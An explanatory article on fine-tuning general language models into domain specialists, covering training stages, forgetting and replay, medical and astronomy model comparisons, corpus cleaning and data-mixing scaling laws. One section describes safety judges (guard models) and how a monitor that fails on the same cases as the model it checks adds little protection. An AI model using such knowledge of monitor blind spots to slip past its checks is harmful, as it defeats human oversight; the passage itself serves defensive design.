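# Fine-tuning general language models into narrow experts and safety judges

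## What it means to specialise a general language model

A general language model is a program trained on a very large and mixed body of text, so the same model can summarise a contract, write code and answer a question about kidneys. Specialising such a model means training it further, on material from one field or on one kind of judgement, until it does that work better. Developers have done this for fields including biomedicine, finance and astronomy. The further training usually costs far less than building a model from nothing, but it can damage the model's other abilities because it changes the stored numbers they depend on.

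### Weights, prediction and loss

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers on to the next layer. The strength of a connection between two units is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting these weights whenever the network makes mistakes. A model with 8 billion parameters, or "8B", has roughly 8 billion weights.

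The mistakes are bad guesses about text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of ways to keep training a language model after its first release, give the standard measure of error, the cross-entropy loss:

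$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the passage, $w_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $P$ is the probability the model gave it. If a clinical note reads "the patient takes 5 mg of" and the next token is "warfarin", a model that gave "warfarin" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss. The formula contains no term for truth or usefulness. Predicting medical text well requires a good deal of medical knowledge, but it also requires predicting the errors that medical texts commonly contain.

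A model with only this training is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given an exam question, it may produce the answer or another exam question, since both often come next in real documents. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on pairs of requests and good answers. The loss has the same form, but the model now has to predict the answer from the request.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests with demonstration answers, and then on human preferences between answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3B-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175B base model. The smaller model, with less than a hundredth of the parameters, almost certainly did not hold more facts, but it answered the question it was asked. This matters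 when evaluating a specialist, because a model can look far more expert after training that changed little except how it answers.

### The order of training

Developers usually train a language model in four stages: pre-training, continued pre-training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models released with the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage, so its figures give a rough idea of how the stages compare in size.

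Pre-training comes first and teaches the model language and general knowledge. It uses most of the training text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Continued pre-training uses the same next-token loss on a smaller, more selective body of text, and it changes what the model can recall and what kind of text it predicts. Olmo 3's version, which Ettinger and colleagues call midtraining, used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pre-training volume, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. A developer who wants a specialist uses the field's papers or a company's documents at this stage.

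Instruction tuning then changes how the model responds to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. This stage refines how the model approaches problems and behaves. For the 32B version of Olmo 3, producing the base model took about 47 days, and the later stages took about 9.

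The training stages are poor substitutes for each other. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 essay from an AI company, argues that reinforcement learning shapes behaviour but teaches new knowledge badly. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model already produces some of the time, and a model that has never seen a firm's internal documents will almost never produce the right answer about them. The feedback also carries little information, because each answer gets a single score, however long it is. Models therefore have to learn new facts mainly by training on text that contains them. In practice the stages overlap somewhat, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into their midtraining mix.

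### Forgetting, replay, LoRA and merging

Forgetting is the loss of an existing ability after new training. Thinking Machines saw a clear case when it trained Qwen3-8B, an open instruction-tuned model, only on the company's internal documents. The model's score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on IF-eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 85% to 45%.

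Replay means mixing general text into the new training data so that the model keeps its existing abilities. The general text can be original training data or text that the model has generated itself. Thinking Machines had no access to Qwen's original data, so the team had Qwen3-8B answer a broad set of chat requests and used those answers. A mix of 70% documents and 30% chat gave 36% on the document questions and 79% on IF-eval. Replay prevented 34 points of the 40-point loss in instruction following, but it reduced the 25-point gain in knowledge by 7 points. Earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had found that their reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at some reading and translation tests, an effect they called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing in updates on pre-training text.

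LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. Where a layer holds a weight matrix $W$, LoRA computes with $W + BA$, and only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ change. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension (the "rank") of 32, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. This saves memory and restricts how the model can change, but the restriction doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old abilities. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the LoRA version learned less from the documents and still lost some of its instruction following.

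Model merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one. The simplest method averages the weights in matching positions, so a weight of 0.20 in one model and 0.40 in the other becomes 0.30. The models normally need a common ancestor, or the weights in matching positions will be unrelated. Ettinger and colleagues did two midtraining runs in parallel and merged the results. Merging can also fix weaknesses in a specialist. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) describes how the astronomy model AstroSage became better at conversation after it was merged with Meta's instruction-tuned model.

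### Three kinds of expertise

A human expert knows the facts of a field, can reason with them, and can judge cases soundly. In people, these abilities tend to occur together. A pharmacist who remembers which drugs thin the blood can usually also work out why a patient is bleeding and say whether a prescription is safe.

A language model can get much better at reasoning without getting better at recalling facts. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32B model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, with the instruction-tuned Olmo 2 of the same size. Olmo 3.1 Think scored far higher on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles (80.1 against 13.3), but lower on PopQA, a set of short factual questions (30.9 against 37.2). The comparison cannot establish why recall fell, because the models differ in their pre-training data as well as in their reasoning training. A single "knowledge"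 score can therefore mislead. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the newer model did better (86.4 against 77.1), presumably because reasoning helps with exam questions.

A verdict differs from both in its output, which is one label from a short list. That makes it easy to score, and a small model can often produce it. It may still depend on the other two, since judging whether a set of chemistry instructions is dangerous requires some chemistry. It also depends on where the line between acceptable and unacceptable lies, which a model can't learn from reading in the field. Pharmacology textbooks, for example, don't cover how much risk a particular hospital will accept.

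### Safety judges

A safety judge is a model that decides whether a request or an output breaks a safety policy, the written rules for what counts as safe. A safety judge fine-tuned for that task alone is a guard model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions filters that block harmful inputs or outputs among the components that developers can add around a model. A safety judge is similar to the "reward model" used in ordinary training, but it has to apply a rule, whereas a reward model predicts which answer people would like better. Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human rankings of answers and used its scores in place of a person's during reinforcement learning.

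A large general model can also act as a safety judge if its instructions include the safety policy, but a small, narrow model is cheaper and faster. This matters because a judge may have to check every request and every answer while a user waits. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so a 1B judge that reads the output of a 100B model adds about 1% to the computation per token. Using a second 100B model as the judge would add far more cost and delay. Thinking Machines also cites privacy as an advantage of small models, since an organisation can run them on its own machines.

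The other argument for a separate judge is independence. A model that checks its own output has the same blind spots when it checks as when it answers, and the wording that led it to produce a harmful answer may also lead it to approve that answer. A separate judge fits what the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, the layering of safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. How much a layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same cases. Suppose the main model complies with one harmful request in ten and the judge misses one harmful output in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one harmful request in a hundred succeeds. The figure stays at one in ten if the judge misses exactly the harmful outputs that the main model produces. A judge built from the same base model as its subject, or trained on that model's own labels,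 probably falls somewhere between these cases, so a developer has to measure the judge's independence and cannot infer it from the system's design.

### From BERT to large specialists

The first language models to be specialised mostly gave labels. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, learned from Wikipedia and books by guessing hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. It is better suited to analysing text than writing it. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) built *BioBERT* by continuing BERT's training on biomedical abstracts and articles, which took 23 days on eight graphics processors for the final version. They then fine-tuned it separately for each task. At finding the names of diseases, drugs and genes, plain BERT scored 2.01 points below the best earlier systems, while BioBERT scored 0.62 above them. At answering biomedical questions, BioBERT beat the earlier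 systems by 12.24 points, but plain BERT already beat them by 7.0, so more than half of the improvement came from the general model.

In the same year, *SciBERT* (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) did similar work for scientific papers in general. Researchers still build small specialist models like these. *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction* (2025) builds on SciBERT and reports the result stated in its title.

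By 2020 general models were trained on far more varied text, and it was no longer obvious that further training on text from one field would help. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues tested this in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on 160 GB of text. They continued its training separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, making one pass through each collection, and then fine-tuned it on two classification tasks per field. The largest gain was in sorting citations in computer science papers by purpose, where the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4, though the test set had only 139 examples. The score for sorting news by topic stayed at 93.9, in a field that already overlapped heavily with RoBERTa's original data.

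The control experiment in "Don't Stop Pretraining" may be its most useful part. To test whether any extra training would help, the researchers also adapted the model to an irrelevant field for each task. This usually left the model worse than no extra training. At spotting partisan news, for example, the original model scored 86.6, while one adapted to computer science papers scored 76.4. Irrelevant training slightly improved results on two of the eight tasks, but most of the benefit of adaptation came from the match between the text and the task.

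Later specialist models were larger and could write text as well as label it. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50B finance model trained from scratch on a collection that was 51% financial and 49% general text. Unlike continued pre-training, this approach did not risk losing earlier abilities, because the model had none. Compared with other models of early 2023, the paper reports large gains on financial tasks and no loss on general ones. Few organisations can afford to train a model of that size from scratch. The AstroSage models returned to BioBERT's approach of continued pre-training, starting from Llama 3.1, Meta's open general model. *AstroMLab 4* (2025) describes the 70B version.

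Early evidence for domain training came largely from classification tasks, such as sorting citations and spotting partisan articles. In form, these tasks are more like a safety judge's work than an astronomer's, but their labels were defined in advance, and the test examples were of the same kind as the training examples. This leaves open whether a developer can add a field's knowledge to a general model without losing abilities it already had. It also leaves open whether the method that makes a model good at astronomy also makes one good at judging safety, where people decide what counts as safe and may change that definition.

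## Deciding whether to specialise at all

Training a specialist model takes data, computing time and careful testing, and the developer may have to repeat much of the work when a better general model comes out. It therefore makes sense to first try remedies that take less work. Medicine has the best evidence on what specialising adds, because researchers there have compared many specialist models with the general models they were trained from.

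### Cheaper options

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that a model receives with each request. A developer can state the task more precisely, describe the format of the answer or add a few worked examples. Even small changes can affect performance. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of medical models, reports that general models could score better when the prompt told them they were helpful medical assistants. Worked examples mostly help with the form of the answer, and they take up room in the prompt that long documents may need.

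Retrieval software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read a fact instead of recalling it. This suits private documents and facts that change, since updating the collection requires no training. Training is also a less reliable way to store such facts. The Thinking Machines model still got most questions about its company's documents wrong after being trained on them. But retrieval can't do much for a model that reads the right passage and draws the wrong conclusion, so fixing that problem requires a stronger general model.

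*MedMeta* (2026) tests how far retrieval can replace medical training by having models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which are papers that pool the results of several studies. It compares MedGemma with Gemma, the general model Google built it from. When the prompt included source material, neither human experts nor language-model graders found a significant difference in quality. When the models had to rely on memory, the language-model graders rated MedGemma 0.403 higher on average (p = 0.004). MedGemma probably knew more medicine, but this mattered little once both models had the relevant material to read.

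| Gap | Try first | When training may be worth it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format or style | Clearer instructions and worked examples | Experts recognise the right style but can't describe it |
| Missing facts | Retrieval or a newer general model | The knowledge is spread over too many documents to fit in a prompt |
| Private or changing documents | Retrieval from the organisation's files | The files use language or codes that general models misread |
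| Weak reasoning | A stronger general model | The organisation's rules or budget exclude stronger models |
| High cost per answer | A smaller general model | The smaller model fails and the volume of work is large |
| Data that must stay on site | An open general model on local machines | Every general model that fits on those machines fails |

Cost and privacy are mainly reasons to use a small open model, although people often cite them as reasons to build a specialist. A hospital can run an 8B general model on its own machines as easily as an 8B medical one. Training a specialist is worth considering only if the general model of that size isn't good enough.

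### Ten medical models against their starting models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven open medical language models with the general models that developers had trained further on medical text to make them. Both models in each pair had the same design and size. On medical knowledge questions, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

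*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to ten language models with 7B to 70B parameters and added questions about clinical notes, the records that doctors write about patients. These notes are a better test of whether medical training helps with hospital work, because they are full of abbreviations and broken grammar, and the training had mostly used published research.

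The researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. They combined eleven layouts for the question and answer (ten random and one default) with ten sets of three examples, which gave up to 110 prompts per model and dataset. They tried these on validation questions and used the best one on the test questions. If a medical model came with a recommended layout, they kept it and searched only over the examples.

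They then measured the difference in accuracy on the same $n$ test questions:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{med}}(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{gen}}(x_i)=y_i]\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when a model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. To see how much $\Delta$ depended on the particular questions, the researchers redrew the test set 10,000 times, allowing repeated questions, and recalculated $\Delta$ each time. They counted a win only if the middle 95% of these values were all above zero, and a loss only if they were all below.

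Suppose that on 500 questions, only the medical model is right on 30 and only the general model is right on 20. The medical model leads by 2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 4.8, which includes zero, so the result is a tie.

On clinical notes with three examples, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. These percentages come from only 30 comparisons (ten models on three datasets), and in two of the datasets the task is to say what an abbreviation stands for. The notes in the other five datasets were too long to leave room for examples. The results without examples cover all eight datasets, and the medical models lost less often in them, with 28.0% wins, 36.0% ties and 36.0% losses.

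Answer format also caused some of the losses. The scoring counted an answer as wrong if the model named several options or didn't address the question. When the researchers forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, the three-example result on notes became 33.3% wins, 23.3% ties and 43.3% losses. The study is therefore stronger evidence that medical training brought no consistent benefit than that it made the models worse at medicine.

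Two models did much better than the rest on notes without examples. Clinical-Camel-70B won 87.5% of its comparisons and Med42-v1-70B won 75%, and neither lost any. Both started from Llama 2 70B, a base model, and had conversations in their training data, so part of their advantage may have come from learning to answer questions. On the three datasets with worked examples, Clinical-Camel won none and lost two. Med42-v1 still won two and tied the third, which suggests that its training did more than teach it to answer questions.

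### Why earlier papers reported larger gains

Jeong and colleagues also looked at how developers had originally tested these models and two medical image models. Of nine releases, six included a comparison with the starting model. Two partly allowed for the effect of the prompt, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

A prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse than a different prompt with the same meaning would. On one set of questions, Clinical-Camel did best with the word "Question" between asterisks, while Llama 2 did best with it after three hash signs. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel's win rate on medical knowledge questions rose from 0% to 54.5%, and its loss rate fell from 36.4% to 0%.

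Leaving out the significance test also exaggerates wins, because a lead of one question then counts as a win. The researchers reproduced both habits across all the language models. On medical knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.0% of comparisons with significance tests and a prompt chosen separately for each model. The same models won 74.2% with prompts chosen only for them and no significance tests.

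The most likely reason the real gains were small is that the general models had already seen much of the text. Nearly all the medical models had trained on papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and large open collections for general pre-training often include PubMed too. When Google's team built MedGemma, it similarly added medical images but no extra medical text during continued pre-training, because the original training mix was already so large. It added medical questions and answers at a later stage.

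Medical training did help when the model was later fine-tuned for a specific task. After Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each medical model and its general counterpart on exam-style questions, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, though the average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, both kinds of model did well after fine-tuning and tied in 90.7% of comparisons, so the task examples mattered far more than the medical text. The researchers used LoRA for the language models and tested only questions with fixed answers, so full fine-tuning or open-ended writing might give a different result.

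### Specialists against newer general models

Later medical models show clearer gains over their starting models. MedGemma 4B scored 64.4% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, against 50.7% for Gemma 3 4B. That gap is far too large to be chance, but MedGemma had trained on other MedQA questions. On MedXpertQA, a harder test not used in its training, it scored 14.2% against Gemma's 11.6%. MedGemma 27B scored 87.7% on MedQA against 74.9% for Gemma 3 27B, but Google notes that MedGemma's score used extra computation at answer time and gives no such note for Gemma, so training may not explain the whole difference.

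Newer general models can outperform specialised ones despite these gains. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own tests, reports relative improvements over the starting model of about 17% for MedGemma 4B and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score. A 4B version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers also beat several larger medical models.

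*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the same kind of comparison for Google's own model. Qwen3 VL 4B is a general model of the same size, released about half a year after Gemma 3, and Gemini 3 Pro is a much larger general model from Google.

| Test (score in %) | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MedQA, licensing questions | 69.1 | 76.8 | 95.1 |
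| EHRNoteQA, questions on discharge summaries | 80.4 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| EHRQA, questions on synthetic patient records | 89.6 | 87.3 | 95.2 |
| DermMCQA, skin images | 73.5 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| PathMCQA, tissue images | 70.0 | 41.8 | 59.1 |
| EyePACS, retinal images | 76.8 | 41.9 | 63.4 |
| MRI scans | 64.7 | 49.6 | 55.5 |

The general models mostly scored higher than MedGemma on text, even though Google's researchers had tuned the prompts for MedGemma by hand. On discharge summaries, the 4B Qwen model scored about as well as the older MedGemma 27B, which scored 90.7%. The general Gemma 3 27B scored 90.3%, so at that size medical training added about four correct answers out of 962.

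MedGemma's large leads over general models are on images. Its training included millions of medical images, many of them never public, so its data advantage was greatest there. Some of the test images came from the same collections as the training images, which probably raises its scores somewhat. The lead may also be temporary. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from outside its training data, the first MedGemma 4B scored 48.1 against 37.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 51.2, though the researchers had changed some prompts in between.

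Specialising can also harm performance in the model's own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares UltraMedical, a medical model, with its general counterpart from the Llama 3.1 8B family on two tests of medical vocabulary. UltraMedical did worse on both and was more overconfident about medical terms. An analysis of the models' internal components suggested that fine-tuning had left the model's knowledge in place but put too much weight on the components that respond to jargon. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

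There is less evidence for law and finance. BloombergGPT outperformed models from early 2023 on financial tasks, but that is little evidence about how specialised models compare with today's general ones. In law, Jeong and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which further training helped a model predict court judgments, but that was also before general models became so strong. The medical results suggest that further training on public judgments or company filings may add little, because general models have probably already been trained on many of them. A bank's internal records are more promising, provided the task needs more than looking up a document.

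### Where specialists have the advantage

Further training is most likely to help where general training data is scarce. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes three general models trained further on German medical text filtered from the web. Specialising a 7B Qwen2.5 model raised its win rate against the general Mistral Small 24B about 3.5-fold. The smaller model may still have lost more often than it won, since a rise from 10% to 35% would also be 3.5-fold. The specialised models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

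A small specialist can also be much cheaper to use. Google's team estimated that the most expensive model in its 2025 comparison had about 500 times the computing cost of MedGemma 4B. The team recommends MedGemma for users who need to work offline, control how the model changes, or keep one fixed version for documentation. An open general model offers those benefits too, so the team favours MedGemma only where its medical training improves the results.

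The strongest results come from training on the exact task. On EHRQA, Gemma 3 27B scored 84.2% and MedGemma 27B scored 86.3%. After reinforcement learning on EHRQA questions about 42 synthetic patients, MedGemma reached 93.6%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95.4%. General medical training thus added about 2 points, and task training added about 7 more. Google didn't report a result for Gemma with the same task training, so the general medical training may have been unnecessary. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) presents the models as starting points for developers to evaluate and adapt.

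The newest version of MedGemma combines training with retrieval. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* describes a model that can call software to fetch patient records and search a hospital's guidelines, then cite the passages it used. The smaller version can run offline on a phone or laptop. According to Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026), Google found that the model improved on Gemma 4, from which it was trained, at retrieving records, doing medical calculations and answering clinical questions from documents. Google made these measurements itself, but they cover more useful skills than recalling textbook facts, which general models already do well.

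### A decision procedure

A developer can settle most of the question before training anything.

1. **Build a test from the real work.** Collect cases that the system will actually face, have experts agree on the answers, and set aside a separate group for choosing prompts. The size depends on the gain that would matter. If exactly one of the two models is right on a tenth of the questions, a 2-point lead needs roughly 1,000 questions before its 95% interval clears zero. A 5-point lead needs about 150.

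2. **Test current general models.** Include the strongest one that the organisation's rules allow and the best one that fits on its own machines. Give each its own prompt, with and without worked examples. If one meets the required standard at an acceptable cost, there is no reason to train.

3. **Find out why the remaining answers are wrong.** Put the relevant passage into the prompt by hand and ask again. If the answer becomes correct, the model lacked information and the developer should build retrieval. If the content was right but the form was wrong, better instructions or examples may be enough. Errors that survive both changes are candidates for training.

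4. **Test any existing specialist against its starting model.** Choose prompts separately, give both models the same retrieved documents and calculate the interval for the difference. A specialist that only ties with its starting model has little to offer unless it improves after task training.

5. **Run a small training trial.** Fine-tune the general model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of the task, and do the same with the specialist if there is one. If both improve equally, the general model is the better choice because it is easier to replace. Continued pre-training becomes worth considering if task training leaves a clear gap and the organisation has a large body of relevant text or images that general models are unlikely to have seen.

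Training is justified if the trained model beats the best untrained system, including its prompt and retrieval, and the whole interval for the gain lies above zero. The gain must also be large enough to matter in use, hold on cases collected later, and cover the cost of training and upkeep without unacceptable damage to other abilities. When the untrained system already meets the standard, a trained model that only matches it is still worth having if it is much cheaper to run. The developer should repeat the comparison when a stronger general model appears, since Qwen3 VL 4B overtook MedGemma's starting generation on medical text within half a year.

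## Adding specialist knowledge by continued pre-training

Developers who add a field's knowledge by continued pre-training have to choose a starting model, assemble the specialist text, and decide how much general text to mix in, what learning rate to use and when to stop. AstroSage is a useful example because its developers published most of these details, including some of their failures.

### Choosing the starting model

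Developers usually start from a base model and leave instruction tuning until later, because training on documents can undo much of it, as it did in Thinking Machines' experiment.

AstroSage-8B began as the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, the third AstroMLab paper (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2024), explains that Llama recalled more astronomy than other models of its size and had a licence that let the team release the result. The team considered adding a token for each paper's catalogue number, but kept Llama's existing tokens because the additions would have greatly enlarged the vocabulary.

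### Building and cleaning the corpus

The largest part of the AstroSage-8B corpus was about 250,000 preprints on astrophysics and general relativity from 2007 to 2024, in their latest versions. The other main parts were nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and about 800 textbooks. The team found the Wikipedia articles by following the site's astronomy categories and the links from their articles, and excluded pages containing words such as "deity" and "sports". Together the three parts came to 3.3 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used to pre-train a general model.

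Most of the documents were PDFs, and the software that turned them into plain text made mistakes. The team looked for damaged paragraphs with a measure called perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}}$$

A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose but can be enormous for garbled text, and some paragraphs in the corpus reached about a trillion. The team removed the 2% of paragraphs with the highest perplexity and rebuilt each document from the rest. This filter also catches tables, where astronomers publish many of their measurements, so it probably removed some correct facts too.

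Fields without a large archive of papers have to find their text elsewhere. Modesitt, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ORBIT*, extracted an astronomy corpus from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens of educational web pages. They began with 101 astronomy words and an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Averaging the 101 vectors gave a vector $A$ for astronomy as a whole, and averaging the words in a page gave a vector $B$ for the page. They kept the page if

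$$\frac{A \cdot B}{|A|\,|B|} > 0.2$$

This left about 20 billion tokens. A small BERT-based model, trained on 50,000 pages that GPT-4o had scored, then scored each remaining page from 0 to 5 for its educational value in astronomy. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left about 10 billion tokens.

Running the cheap word filter before the scoring model saves a great deal of money. Modesitt and colleagues estimated that scoring the whole collection would take 12,000 hours on one graphics processor and cost $16,200. Filtering by words first cut the estimated total to $206, assuming the filter discards 99% of the text. In astronomy it kept about 1.5%, which would bring the cost nearer to $300.

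The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on 1 billion tokens chosen at random from the resulting data. Its score on the astronomy section of MMLU rose from 69.1% to 76.3%, but that section has only 152 questions, so the gain amounts to 11 answers. On AstroBench, which has 4,425 questions, the score rose from 61.5% to 69.7%, a gain too large to be chance. However, *AstroMLab 4* reports a score of 75.2% for the original Llama 3 8B on a cleaned version of AstroBench, which is higher than the score of ORBIT's trained model. Part of the gain may therefore reflect how the researchers asked the questions, since the model may have learned to handle their format.

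Private text should offer more, since general models can't have been trained on it. *DACP* (Fu, Khasanova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the telephone software company Dialpad continued training two small models on transcripts of business calls. The company sampled 50 million transcripts of calls that lasted at least two minutes and had at least two speakers, then kept the 25 million with the most varied vocabulary. After removing personal details, it had about 25 billion tokens, and it added the same amount of general web text.

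To measure what the further training contributed, Fu and colleagues gave the original and further-trained models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of the company's tasks. They compared summaries with ROUGE-1, a score for how many words a summary shares with a reference answer. For lists of what people had agreed to do after a call, the further training raised Mistral 7B's score from 54.0 to 57.4, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 56.3 to 56.8. The gains were much larger on a public set of meetings that the instruction tuning hadn't covered, where Mistral rose from 8.8 to 23.4. The original Mistral scored so low there that it was probably failing to produce a proper summary at all. For Llama on the company's own tasks, 25 billion tokens of private text added very little beyond what the task examples had taught it.

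### Holding out test sources

Developers have to keep test material out of the training data from the start, because removing a document's influence after training is very difficult. AstroBench (which AstroMLab calls AstroMLab-1) takes its questions from 885 articles in the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics*. De Haan's team left these articles out of the training corpus. Otherwise, the model could have scored well by memorising the source passages.

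Leaving a review out of the training data doesn't remove its facts, since the review summarises research reported in other papers. This is useful in a knowledge test, because the model can still answer a question correctly if it learned the fact from the original papers, in different words. The makers of general models had no reason to exclude the reviews, so those models may have an advantage over AstroSage. Llama 3.1 may also have been trained on the reviews before AstroSage's training began.

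The equivalent for a company is to hold out whole documents, together with their drafts and copies. If it splits each document at random between training and testing, the training text will contain passages closely related to the test passages, and the test score will be too high.

### How much general text to mix in

Replay reduces forgetting, but each general token uses computation that could go to domain text. Developers used to choose the ratio of general to domain text by trial and error. In 2024, two groups tried to predict the best ratio from small experiments.

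Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, fitted a formula for the loss after continued pre-training:

$$L(N,D,r) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $r$ is the share of the training mix that comes from the kind of text whose loss the formula predicts. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as training gets longer. The last term rises steeply when $r$ is small, because a model learns little chemistry from a mix that contains hardly any. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The developer fits the constants twice, once for domain loss and once for general loss.

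The researchers trained Qwen1.5 models with 0.5B, 1.8B and 4B parameters on six fields, at nine ratios each. The formula explained more than 97% of the variation in loss. It also predicted the general loss of a 7B model they had not used to fit it.

To choose a ratio, a developer sets a limit on how much general loss may rise, then finds the domain share that gives the lowest domain loss within that limit. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of mixing methods, describes this as the most common approach. Que and colleagues tried it for a 1.8B model learning chemistry from a mix of 10 billion tokens, allowing general loss to rise by at most 3%. The formula recommended 92.4% chemistry and predicted a general loss of 2.9458. The actual loss was 2.9445, up from 2.8602 before training.

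That prediction is very close, but it doesn't mean that 8% general text is enough to protect a model. The researchers chose to allow a 3% rise in loss, and with a stricter limit the formula would have given a larger share of general text. A 3% rise from 2.86 is about 0.086, which means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 8% on average.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, set a stricter condition. They call a domain share feasible if domain loss falls, general loss ends no more than a small tolerance above where it began, and general loss is level or falling by the end of training. The highest feasible share is the critical mixture ratio. They pre-trained four models of 460M to 3.1B parameters on 200 billion tokens of general text, then trained them on another 20 billion tokens of a mix of domain and general text. In most runs, general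 loss rose at first and then fell.

For the 460M model, the critical ratio was 29.8% with financial text and 36.7% with academic papers. The general training data already contained more academic papers than financial text, so the model had to adjust less to the papers. The ratio for financial text rose to 34.9% with the 940M model. Gu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for new knowledge, but a rise of 5 points between two small models is weak evidence about a 70B model.

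Much of the difference between 30% and 92% probably comes from how the two groups defined acceptable damage. They also used different starting models, fields and amounts of text. Their work shows how to find a ratio for a particular project, but neither figure is a safe default. Both groups measured loss averaged over ordinary text, which can miss serious damage to one ability, such as instruction following.

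When domain text is scarce, adding some general text can also improve learning of the domain. Que and colleagues trained a 1.8B model on a fixed 5 billion tokens of music data and varied how much general text they added. Domain loss was lowest, at 0.7309, when music made up 73.2% of the mix, the share the formula had recommended. At 80% music, the loss was 0.7398. The curve is uneven, however, and the loss at 77% was only 0.0027 above the minimum, so the exact percentage matters little.

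The method takes a fair amount of compute because the developer has to train several models at several ratios. To reduce this, Que and colleagues added a term to the formula for how easily a model learns a new field, which they estimated from its starting loss and how fast the loss first fell. This needs only about 1% of the usual training for the new field. When fitted on four fields and tested on the other two, the formula explained about 99% of the variation in general loss but 86% in domain loss.

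### Learning rate and stopping

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of pre-training so that the weights settle. They have to raise it again for continued pre-training, or the model will barely learn, but a high rate also overwrites more of what the model learned earlier. The rate usually starts near zero, rises to a peak during a short warm-up and later declines.

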